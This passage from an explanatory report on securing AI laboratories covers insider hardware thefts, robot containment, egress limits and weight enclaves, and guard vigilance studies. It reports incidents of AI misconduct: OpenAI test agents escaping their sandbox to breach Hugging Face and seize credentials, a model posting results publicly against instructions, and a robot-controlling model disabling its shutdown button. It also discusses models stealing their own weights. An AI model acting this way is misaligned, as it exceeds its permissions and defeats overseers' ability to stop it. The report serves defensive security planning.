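T-Mobile's staff noticed the same day that the arm was missing and contacted A.X. He denied having it, then said he had found it in his bag and that it was there by mistake. He brought it back when the laboratory reopened in the morning. T-Mobile had recovered the arm quickly, but F.W. had already spent part of the night measuring and photographing it, and had emailed the pictures to China. After that, T-Mobile allowed no one from Huawei's US company into the laboratory without an escort.

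Huawei told T-Mobile that the two men had acted on their own and that it had dismissed them. T-Mobile sued in 2014. In 2017 a Seattle jury awarded it $4.8 million for breach of contract. The jury awarded nothing for the trade secrets because it found that their loss had neither harmed T-Mobile nor unjustly enriched Huawei.

The criminal case has taken much longer. Two Huawei companies pleaded not guilty in Seattle, and the judge set a trial for March 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Device Manufacturer and its U.S. Affiliate Arraigned on Charges*. In *Huawei's Long-Awaited NY RICO Trial Moved To Fall*, Bishop (April 2026) still counted two US criminal cases against the company, one of them a broader prosecution in Brooklyn.

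The Brooklyn case reached a verdict first. On 24 November 2026, the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). The jury acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The convicted defendants include both companies charged in Seattle, and Tappy was part of the evidence, according to Business Standard's *Huawei convicted in US of aiding Iran, bank fraud and stealing tech*. The judge is due to sentence them on 14 September 2027.

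Huawei's lawyers say they will appeal. They described the thefts as isolated acts by a few of more than 200,000 employees, and the acquittal on racketeering gives that description some support. The trade-secret verdict counts against the claim that A.X. and F.W. acted alone, but it covered material from several companies, so it doesn't confirm every detail of the Tappy story. It's unclear whether the Seattle charges will go to trial.

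### A server from Apple's car laboratory

Xiaolang Zhang, who designed and tested circuit boards for Apple's self-driving car project, could get in with his own badge. The project was secret, and Apple had told about 5,000 of its more than 135,000 full-time employees about it. The FBI agent Eric Proudfoot set out the case in *Criminal Complaint* (2018).

Zhang was on paternity leave for most of April 2018. Badge records and camera footage show him on Apple's campus at about 9.14 on the evening of Saturday 28 April. He went into the software and hardware laboratories and left within an hour, carrying a keyboard, some cables and a large box. Company policy didn't allow him to be there during his leave, but his badge still worked. He later said that colleagues had shown him a proprietary chip that evening, so they apparently didn't question his presence.

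No one reviewed the records until Zhang had resigned. On Monday 30 April he told his supervisor that he was moving back to China, and then that he planned to join XMotors, a Chinese electric-car company also known as Xpeng. The supervisor found him evasive and called in security, who took his Apple devices and cut off his access. The review began the next day and also found a burst of downloading. In one database of technical documents, Zhang had generated 3,390 rows of activity in two days, compared with 1,484 in the nine months to March.

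Apple's investigators interviewed Zhang on 2 May, and he at first denied having been on campus or taken anything. After they told him they knew about the Saturday visit, he admitted to it and to taking two circuit boards and a server from the hardware laboratory. He brought them back, along with his wife's laptop, to which he had copied Apple's files.

Fortune (2022) reported that cameras had caught Zhang taking the boards and the server. Proudfoot's affidavit gives a slightly different account, in which Zhang admitted removing them before his leave began. If so, the cameras recorded a removal that nobody was watching, and the server had been gone for at least a month by the time of the interview. The affidavit mentions no earlier report that the server was missing, though it was only meant to justify an arrest and may leave things out. A monthly count of the equipment in the hardware laboratory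 should have revealed the loss.

Agents arrested Zhang on 7 July at San Jose airport, after he had passed through security on his way to China. The charge was based on one 25-page file of circuit-board schematics, not on the hardware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018) records that he pleaded not guilty. He changed his plea to guilty in August 2022, and in 2024 the court sentenced him to 120 days in prison.

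Apple had better records than T-Mobile but found out later. At T-Mobile, people working beside the robot noticed a stranger, and then a missing arm, within hours. Apple had good records of Zhang's Saturday evening, but no one had a reason to read them until Monday. The easiest improvement would have been an automatic alert when somebody on leave uses a badge.

### Fences, stop buttons and batteries

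A mobile robot can leave a laboratory on its own, so the laboratory needs a way to contain it. The closest existing rules are industrial safety standards. ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the areas they work in. ISO 3691-4, from 2023, covers driverless trucks such as those in warehouses, and the US standard R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. These standards are meant to prevent injuries, and keeping robots on the premises is at most a side effect.

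An interlocked gate on a robot enclosure trips a switch when it opens, which stops the robot. The robot normally restarts only after someone closes the gate and gives a separate command. The interlock was designed for people walking in, but it also stops a robot from walking out. A mobile robot has to receive the stop signal by radio, so it should also stop whenever it loses the radio link, because it otherwise can't distinguish a failed transmitter from a closed gate.

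An emergency stop must either cut the machine's power at once or bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut the power. Either is fine for a robot on wheels, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, possibly onto the person who pressed the button, which gives its operators a reason to hesitate to press it. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard for robots that must keep balancing to stay upright.

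A tether is crude but very dependable. Developers often hang a walking robot from an overhead frame to stop it falling, and this also keeps it from leaving. Once the robot is off the frame, its battery limits how far it can go. A robot that walks at 1.5 metres a second on a two-hour battery could in principle cover almost 11 kilometres, but with a ten-minute charge it can cover only 900 metres. Removing the battery overnight and locking it away stops the robot from walking off and makes it harder for a thief to walk it to a vehicle.

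Outdoors, developers often use a geofence, a boundary in software that the robot checks against its satellite position. The boundary has to sit some way inside the real edge of the test site. The margin is the position error, plus the distance covered before the robot reacts, plus the braking distance:

margin = e + vt + v²/2a

A robot's geofence needs a safety margin of *e* + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *e* is the position error, *v* the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. With an error of 5 metres, a speed of 1.5 metres a second, a reaction time of one second and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the margin is about 7.6 metres. Most of that is satellite error, which grows beside tall buildings. Indoors the satellite signal may disappear. If the geofence runs on the same computer as the robot's navigation, one crash can disable both.

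Sensible rules for an outdoor test follow from these limits. Someone shuts the gate and checks it before the battery goes in. One person only watches the robot, holding a stop button and staying within its range. The battery holds only slightly more charge than the test needs.

### The robot that left its test site in Perm

In June 2016 a robot rolled out of a test site in the Russian city of Perm and stopped in the road, where it held up traffic. Its maker, Promobot, said an engineer had left a gate open during a test of autonomous movement. The robot travelled about 50 metres before its battery ran out. Soon afterwards the company said the robot had tried to leave again, despite reprogramming, and might have to be dismantled.

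Many people suspected a publicity stunt. Promobot makes robots to attract customers at shops and exhibitions, pictures of the robot spread worldwide, and almost everything known about the cause comes from the company. In 2019 it claimed that a self-driving Tesla had run over one of its robots in Las Vegas, and many people suspected that was a stunt too. A robot certainly stood in the road in Perm, but someone could have left the gate open either by accident or on purpose.

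A more recent "escape" turned out to be arranged. In a video that spread in November 2024, a small robot called Erbai enters a Shanghai showroom at night and a line of larger robots follows it out. Erbai's maker later said it had set up the test with the consent of the larger robots' manufacturer.

The better-documented incidents are less dramatic. At a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing in April 2025, one robot veered into a barrier soon after the start and brought down its operator in front of reporters. A fence is a good remedy for this kind of loss of control.

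An attacker can also take over a robot's controls. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree that let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control. A thief outside the fence could use such a flaw to steer the robot out to him.

None of these cases shows a robot trying to get away. A robot told to explore open space will go through an open gate, even repeatedly, because the gate is open space. That may be all that happened in Perm, if the company's account is true. To show that a robot was pursuing an aim, its developer would need to close the gate and see whether the robot looked for another way out, then move the exit and see whether its behaviour changed accordingly. The developer would also need to publish logs of what the robot sensed and which commands its software issued.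 Promobot is not known to have published such tests or logs, and no well-documented public case seems to meet this standard.

In 2026 Palisade Research reported an experiment in which a language model controlled a robot dog and could see a person about to press the robot's shutdown button. In some trials the model changed the software so that the button no longer worked. It was finishing a patrol task and did not try to leave the room, and the researchers had given it access to the code it changed. Even so, a laboratory should wire the stop button directly to the motors' power supply so that the model can't disable it through software.

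## Stopping copies from leaving over the network

Someone can send a copy of a model's weights out over a laboratory's network from a desk inside the building or from another country, and searching bags at the doors won't stop them. The network therefore needs its own checkpoints, where software or hardware checks outgoing data and blocks any that isn't authorized to leave.

### Few copies and few exits

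The simplest measure is to keep the weights on as few machines as possible. Staff can watch every connection if only three servers hold them. With copies on forty machines, including some that people have forgotten, a thief needs access only to the least protected machine.

The laboratory also has to restrict outside connections. Most office computers can contact any internet address that isn't on a list of banned ones. For machines near the weights, it is safer to block every connection that nobody has approved. The list of approved connections needs as much care as the list of people with badges. If an internal service is allowed to fetch software from the internet, whoever takes over that service can also use its internet connection.

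Under two-party approval, nobody can open the weights without a colleague's permission. Anthropic uses this system and also makes access expire automatically, so a thief who steals one employee's login is less likely to reach the weights. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard requires at least one of the two people to come from the highest vetting tier. They also suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography, for example by giving each person only part of a key. This is stronger than an approval form, which an administrator may be able to bypass. As with removal passes, neither method helps if a busy colleague approves every request.

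Programs, like people, need approval, because any program that runs beside the weights may be able to read them. With signed code, a reviewer approves a program and the laboratory attaches a digital signature to it. The server checks the signature and does not run the program if even one character has changed since it was signed. The signature shows that the program is the one the reviewer approved, but the reviewer may have misunderstood it. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker might combine several separately approved operations to get data out, and that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

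### How long a terabyte takes

Under an egress limit, the transfer time is the file's size divided by the permitted rate. Network rates are in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte | Share sent in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 45% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 0.45% |
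| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.045% |

These figures assume that the thief gets the whole allowance, day and night. Legitimate traffic normally takes some of it, which slows the thief down. But compressing the weights shortens the transfer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression could cut it from months to days, so a laboratory shouldn't rely on the full times in the table.

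The limit gives staff time to notice the theft, but only if they are monitoring for it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the attacker each day, so a transfer lasting *T* days finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If the daily chance of detection is 5 per cent, a transfer of 9.3 days succeeds about 62 per cent of the time, and one of 93 days less than 1 per cent of the time. If nobody is looking, *p* is zero and both succeed. In practice the chance of detection varies from day to day, and probably falls over Christmas, but the formula shows why a tenfold cut in the transfer rate can matter so much.

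A laboratory can use the same arithmetic to set a limit on outgoing traffic. If it trusts its staff to find a leak within 30 days, the limit for a one-terabyte model is about 3 megabits per second, and should be lower to allow for compression. The laboratory should also keep a running total of the data that has left, because a thief who stays under the limit can still copy the whole model eventually.

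An attacker who gains administrator rights can change a limit set in software. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if the attacker controls the computers behind it and nobody has noticed. They also retain a US government control that requires organisations to test for exfiltration. In a good test, a team would try to send out a harmless file as large as the model, without warning the people on duty, and record how much left before someone cut the connection.

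### What the limit costs

A tight limit on outgoing bandwidth causes little inconvenience if the laboratory only needs to send out text. One megabit per second is enough for roughly 20,000 English words every second, far more than a few hundred researchers can read. Images, video and experimental data take up much more. A researcher who wants to copy 200 gigabytes of measurements of a model's internal workings to another machine would wait about 44 hours at 10 megabits per second, even with the whole allowance to herself. She would do better to run the analysis next to the model and send out only the results, but someone would have to approve her analysis code first.

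A tight limit on outgoing data is harder to set when the model serves the public. If answers to customers total a gigabit per second, the laboratory can't set the limit below that without cutting customers off. The limit works best when the model is much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this size difference as an assumption and say that a laboratory needs other controls where it doesn't hold.

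Before a company can limit how fast data leaves its systems, it has to find out what data leaves and why. Anthropic says that this work also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks generally.

### Weight Enclaves

The draft SL5 standard combines these measures in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network that contains the weights and only the machines that need direct access to them. These are the machines that train the model, run it, adjust it or study its internal workings. The enclave sits within a larger research network that has no connection to any outside network.

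Only tested and signed code may run inside the enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers and AI models can still try out unfinished programs in the larger network. According to the draft, future models will write their own experiments and run them on confined machines outside the enclave. A model can therefore answer questions from inside the enclave but can't simply write a program and run it beside its own weights, which is useful if the model itself might try to steal them.

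Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave. To stay within the limit, Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining results before sending them, or removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. But safety staff often read that reasoning to see what a model is trying to do, so a laboratory that removes it at the boundary would have to run its monitoring inside the enclave.

Because the enclave has no outside connections, customers also couldn't use a model inside it over the internet. For a company that makes its money by selling access to its best model, this would be a much larger loss than a slow connection. The draft is mainly meant for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where the most valuable use of the model would be internal.

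Each enclave must be in a single building or site, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. If a laboratory needs to move more data than the limit allows, it must carry the data on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether a long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series.

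The rule makes it very hard to train a model across several sites, because the machines have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and a full update can be about as large as the model itself. At 10 megabits per second, one exchange of a terabyte would take more than nine days. A van carrying the same terabyte on an hour's drive would average 2.2 gigabits per second, but conventional training can't stop for an hour at each exchange. The draft mentions a form of training that exchanges updates once a day by physical media, but calls the idea speculative and accepts that training across sites may prove infeasible.

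Carrying the weights between sites on drives makes them very hard to steal over the network, but it brings back the risk of theft at the door, because employees with valid passes now carry the weights past the guards. Two sites that each send the other a drive every day would make 730 such trips a year. The drives need the same sealed cases, serial-number checks and second signatures as other valuable objects, and somebody has to confirm that every drive arrives and that staff wipe or destroy it afterwards. The drives are encrypted, so the courier should never carry the key as well.

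### What Anthropic and OpenAI have described

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress limits of its own, as part of a set of more than 100 security controls. Its systems can block a transfer when unusual traffic suggests that someone is taking the weights. Anthropic said it expected eventually to make the limits low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to finish before being detected. The announcement gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't tell how long a transfer would take.

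Anthropic's limit, as described in 2025, depends more on detection than the SL5 draft's, which is meant to make theft impractical even if nobody notices it. The two limits are also designed for different attackers. Anthropic's controls implement its ASL-3 standard, which covers most criminals and corporate spies but excludes state programmes that specifically target the company and "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Two-party approval should still make theft harder for them.

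The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI blocked outside connections unless someone had explicitly approved them. This can stop even a tiny transfer to an unapproved computer, which a limit on the volume of outgoing data would let through. But it doesn't slow a large transfer over an approved connection, so a laboratory needs both controls.

Outsiders can't check how well any of this works. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied what leading developers publish about their controls. They found a fair amount about the controls but very little about who writes the policies they enforce. The public may therefore know that an egress limit exists without knowing who can raise it. Each company may well have someone with that job, but if a researcher can get the limit raised temporarily to meet a deadline,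 it matters who approves the change and who reverses it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI models got past its controls on outside connections. The company was testing how well the models could attack computer systems, and ran them as agents in an isolated environment without direct internet access. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools. They got out through an internal service that was allowed to fetch software from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

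The agents were looking for answers to the test and, according to Fortune (2026), hoped to find them in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of source code. OpenAI also found that the agents had gained administrator control of a computing cluster in its own research network and reached credentials for the service that stores its cloud secrets. For the security of model weights, the breach of OpenAI's network is at least as serious as the one at Hugging Face, because credentials often give an intruder access to the files he wants.

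The main events were as follows:

- **8 July:** The agents gained access to the internet. Some had already done so in May, before OpenAI rebuilt the service they used.
- **11 to 13 July:** They broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **19 July:** A security alert at OpenAI led staff to investigate.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face.
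- **21 July:** OpenAI made its involvement public.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and contained it without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't yet know that the attack came from its own test when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

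The agents had been online for 11 days when the alert came. OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs that might have prompted it to look sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If someone had started sending out a one-terabyte model on 8 July at 10 megabits per second, the transfer would have finished on 17 July, two days before the alert. At 1 megabit per second, about 12 per cent of the model would have left by the time of the alert.

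### Whether any weights left

There is no public evidence that any model weights left OpenAI during the incident. The company's accounts describe agents taking credentials, code and data from Hugging Face, not copying themselves there, but its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), doesn't explicitly rule out a loss of weights.

An agent can act outside its test environment without the model copying itself out. The Hugging Face agents sent commands over the internet, but the model that produced those commands kept running on computers OpenAI controlled. When OpenAI shut the model down, the agents stopped. If the model had copied its weights to a computer elsewhere and started running there, shutting down OpenAI's own computers would not have stopped that copy.

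Weight theft and attacks by agents also need different checkpoints. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If each event required 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, the whole attack would have fitted through a limit of 1 megabit per second in about 23 minutes. A limit that delays the theft of weights for three months would hardly have slowed these agents. To stop them, OpenAI needed to control which computers they could contact, including through other services.

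### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first denied all outgoing network access to the affected research environment, and later removed the service through which the agents had escaped. It says it is now restricting outgoing connections across its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations. It is also putting separate network controls around each test environment and around the cluster that contains it, so an agent that defeats one should still face the other. OpenAI bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a restricted service that stores copies of web pages.

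The company also had to find and secure its weights, which is much easier to do before an emergency. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible for the attack and locked down their weights. Six days later it found and shut down another saved version that had seen little use. It then moved the copies into restricted storage, deleted those in the original research locations and began changing the encryption keys.

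Faster response is another part of the plan. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying behaviour, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In those 60 minutes, nearly half of a one-terabyte model could leave at 1 gigabit per second, but less than 0.5% at 10 megabits per second.

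OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate itself, after studying how these particular agents behaved, so it is weaker evidence than catching a new kind of escape would be.

OpenAI reported that the changes were very expensive and delayed its research. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it estimates that monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The expense and delay seem reasonable for tests of models that can break into other companies, but they also give every research team a reason to ask for an exception.

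### Other agents that got out

In another, smaller case, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the model posted them to a public code-sharing site, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*. Here too, only a message got out, not the model itself. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and later restored it in a limited form, with new safeguards.

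Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had attacked real systems during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, notes that the Anthropic and Meta incidents were all tied to tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular. A laboratory's own limits on outgoing connections don't apply on an outside tester's network, so the laboratory has to check which connections that network allows.

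## How reliable guards are, and whether they arrive in time

Most of the checks described so far depend on a person noticing something and acting on it, whether at a bag search, a camera screen or a network console. Psychologists have measured how well people do this since the 1940s, and government testers have tested guards by trying to smuggle weapons past them. None of these measurements come from AI laboratories, so their relevance depends on how closely each setting resembles one.

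### Attention over a long watch

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He published his best-known results in 1948.

In Mackworth's two-hour test, people watched a pointer move one step every second on a blank dial. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in each later half-hour. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the misses, since *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people made mistakes.

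Psychologists call this fall in performance the vigilance decrement. Most of it came early in Mackworth's test, which is a problem for any plan to have a guard watch camera screens for a twelve-hour shift. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, describes an early experiment in which people reacted more and more slowly over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption. A laboratory can get much of the benefit of a break at no extra cost by rotating guards every half-hour between the screens, the door and a patrol.

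A detection rate can fall for two reasons, however. The watcher may have become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, or he may see it just as well but be more reluctant to press the key. *Beyond detection rate* argues that many vigilance studies can't separate these causes because they count only detections. Rest may help a guard who no longer sees the signal, but if he sees it and decides it is probably nothing, a supervisor has to make it easier for him to risk a false alarm.

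Mackworth's task is much more like watching a camera screen or a list of network alerts than guarding a door. A door guard walks about, talks to people and has something to do every few seconds. His main difficulty is that almost nobody he checks is stealing.

### Looking for something that is almost never there

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. They showed people cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects and asked whether any was a tool. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 picture in 100 did. People also answered "no" much faster when tools were rare, which suggests that they had learned to give up sooner.

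The same laboratory repeated the experiment in 2007 with realistic X-ray images of luggage, and searchers missed 46 per cent of the rare targets. Others have since found the effect in searches for skin lesions and road hazards. The most persuasive replication involved breast-cancer specialists, and it shows that training doesn't remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped images of known cancers into the specialists' ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and later showed them the same cancers in a set where it was common. The specialists missed 30 per cent in the clinic and 12 per cent in the other set, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade summary of the study.

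Real thefts from a laboratory would be far rarer than 1 in 100. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* examined how well people find very rare items, using data from millions of searches in *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players look for banned items in X-rayed bags. Players found 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Thirty of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, and players found only 27 per cent of those. People playing on a phone have less at stake than guards, so the exact figures may not apply to guards. The drop is still steep, and it occurred among players who were finding plenty of other banned items. A guard who regularly catches people with forgotten phones may therefore be no better at finding a stolen memory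 card.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, offer a more hopeful reading of the laboratory experiments, arguing that many misses are slips. A person who has pressed "no" two hundred times in a row presses it again before he has finished looking, and often realises his mistake a moment later. When searchers could correct their last answer, misses fell sharply. If this is right, a laboratory should give the guard a few seconds to change his mind, for instance by keeping the outer door of the exit vestibule locked until he has finished checking the bag and looked up.

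But slips can't be the whole explanation. A radiologist writing a report on a mammogram isn't racing to press a key, and in other experiments people still missed rare targets when they had to wait before answering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials and asked them about their wandering thoughts. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare targets. If so, a few extra seconds at the door won't help a guard whose mind is wandering.

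### Dummy targets and other remedies

Researchers have tried many ways to make people better at finding rare things, and most have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people after each trial whether they had been right. This also led them to report more targets that weren't there.

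Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list other remedies that failed. Showing people which parts of the picture they hadn't yet looked at didn't help. Filming people made them better at finding targets in general, but they still did worse when the targets were rare. Another group asked people to pick whichever object looked *most like* the target. This eliminated the effect, but a guard who worked this way would have to pick out the most suspicious object in every bag. When a later group also asked people to decide whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect came back.

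Becker and colleagues had more success with dummy targets. Their student volunteers looked for a letter T among Ls, or for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Throughout the task, the experimenters inserted extra trials that always contained a target, and after each one they showed the volunteer where it was. In one experiment, detection of the real targets rose from 68 to about 76 per cent, and false alarms did not increase significantly.

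The improvement depended on what the dummies looked like. When every dummy was a T, people got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking suggested that they improved because they looked earlier at shapes that resembled the usual dummy. They didn't search more of the picture. A laboratory worried about memory cards should therefore test its guards with hidden memory cards, since it should expect guards tested with circuit boards to get better only at finding circuit boards.

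Airports in many countries do something similar. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and tells the screener immediately if he has spotted it. Airports use it mainly to train and monitor staff, but it may also help by making threats seem less rare. A laboratory that X-rays bags could use the same software at little extra cost. One that searches bags by hand would need people to carry dummy items. If staff make 500,000 exits a year, putting something to find in 1 per cent of bags would take about 5,000 dummy carriers a year, or 14 a day. Wolfe's volunteers still missed 30 per cent of targets at that rate.

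It also isn't clear that dummies are the best use of the money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting them in a breast-screening task worked no better than having two people read each image. The evidence on paired searchers is mixed too, but a second guard at the exit has other uses, such as making the first harder to bribe.

Money and motivation improve detection somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found more of the rare targets when rewards were unequal, though rarity still had more influence than reward. A bonus for finding a dummy drive is worth trying, as long as it isn't so large that guards start staging finds.

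### What covert tests have found

In a covert test, testers try to get past guards who don't know they are being tested. This measures how the whole checkpoint performs, including its queues, machines and tired staff, which no experiment with letters can do.

The most famous results are from US airports. In June 2015 ABC News reported that Department of Homeland Security testers posing as passengers got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The full results were classified, so outsiders know little about how the testers chose the airports or hid the items.

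Research papers have since cited the figure as a 95 per cent miss rate for baggage screeners, which is not quite what the tests measured. In one test, the machine worked and raised an alarm, but the officer who then patted the tester down failed to find the fake explosive taped to his back. The tests show that the checkpoints performed terribly against people who knew how they operated, but they don't show that screeners miss 95 per cent of weapons when looking at X-ray images.

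The airport testers had inside knowledge, which makes their result less typical of ordinary smugglers but more relevant to a laboratory, where an employee who leaves through the same exit every evening can learn which guards check the side pockets of bags.

Better-documented tests come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) examines the agency of that name, which oversees about 13,000 contract guards at federal buildings. In 2024 investigators tried 27 times, at 14 buildings, to carry in a bag containing a police baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. The guards missed the item 13 times.

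Even if GAO had picked the buildings at random, which it didn't, 14 detections in only 27 tests would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 32 to 71 per cent. But the Federal Protective Service ran its own covert tests from 2020 to 2023, and guards missed the item in about half of the 488 that GAO considered usable. Because the two results agree, "about half" is a fairly solid figure for these guards and these items. In older tests by the service, which GAO reported in 2010, guards found 18 of 53 items. The later rate looks like an improvement, though the older tests may have used different items.

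The same guards detected more than 750,000 prohibited items over those four years, but nobody knows how many they missed, so their detection rate is unknown. The total works out to a little over one item per guard per month, so even at buildings open to the public, guards spend most of their time looking at harmless bags.

| Tests | Attempts | Guards or screeners failed |
|---|---|---|
| US airports, reported 2015 | 70 | 67 |
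| Federal buildings, reported by GAO in 2010 | 53 | 35 |
| Federal buildings, the service's own tests, 2020–2023 | 488 | About half |
| Federal buildings, GAO's tests, 2024 | 27 | 13 |

All of these tests concern people bringing weapons in. A laboratory mostly wants to stop people taking data and equipment out, and a memory card is much harder to find in a bag than a baton. But a laboratory has far fewer people to check than an airport. It can also list what each person may carry and ban bags altogether, while guards at a public building have to let strangers in with anything legal. Still, I would want to see a laboratory's own test results before believing that its guards find more than half of what people hide.

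The laboratory needs to run many such tests. If guards catch ten testers out of ten, their true detection rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, because guards with that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of catching all ten. To support a claim of 95 per cent with the same confidence, they would have to catch 59 in a row without advance warning. The laboratory should also count how many innocent people the guards stop, because guards who stop everyone would pass every test.

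A site that tests its guards should also record why each test failed. The Federal Protective Service's database listed "human factor" as the reason in more than 80 per cent of cases, although the accompanying descriptions sometimes included a more specific cause, such as faulty equipment or a botched second search. Retraining was also poorly targeted. After missing a mock bomb, some guards took a course on detecting explosives, while others took one on searching sensitive areas of the body.

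### Asleep at Peach Bottom

Guards also have to respond when somebody else raises the alarm, and some at the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania were not alert enough to do so. In 2007 a guard there filmed his colleagues on four occasions, and the recordings reached a New York television station, WCBS. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2007), which regulates US reactors, confirmed that the recordings showed guards who were "inattentive", its word for guards who appeared to be asleep: five at once on 12 March, three on 9 June, one on 20 June and three on 10 August.

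The sleeping guards were all in the "ready room" rather than on posts. NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) explains that guards between patrols could read, eat or relax there, provided they stayed ready to respond. The plant's security plan relied on them to respond, so when several were asleep at once, the plant had fewer responders available than the required minimum.

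These five guards shared a room, a shift and apparently a habit of dozing on duty, so they fell asleep together. If each had dozed a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all five would have been asleep at once only 0.001% of the time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards at once. Adding a sixth guard to the same room would have done little to prevent it.

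Several checks had missed the problem. In March a former security manager wrote to the NRC that guards were sleeping on duty. The NRC passed the complaint to the plant's operator, Exelon, which interviewed staff and reported in May that it couldn't substantiate it. NRC inspectors found no inattentive guards that spring either. Exelon also promised to check fixed posts twice a shift, but those checks may not have covered the room, which wasn't a post. Only one of the guards in the room said he had reported the others, and guards told inspectors that they feared the consequences of raising concerns like this.

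The plant had come through a mock attack in April 2006 with no findings against it. Plants know roughly when these exercises are coming, so the result shows how guards perform when they are awake and expecting trouble. A laboratory also needs to know what its guards are doing during an ordinary night shift. It can find out cheaply by calling the response team at irregular times, asking them to go to a particular door, and timing them.

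Most laboratories don't need a force that could fight off saboteurs at a reactor. But a laboratory's response team would also get bored, because it would spend nearly all its time waiting for something that doesn't happen, and nearly all its alarms will have innocent causes.

### Five thousand false alarms

Suppose staff and visitors leave a laboratory 500,000 times a year, and on one of those occasions somebody is carrying a stolen drive. The exit check catches 80 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people, which would be very good by the standards of the covert tests.

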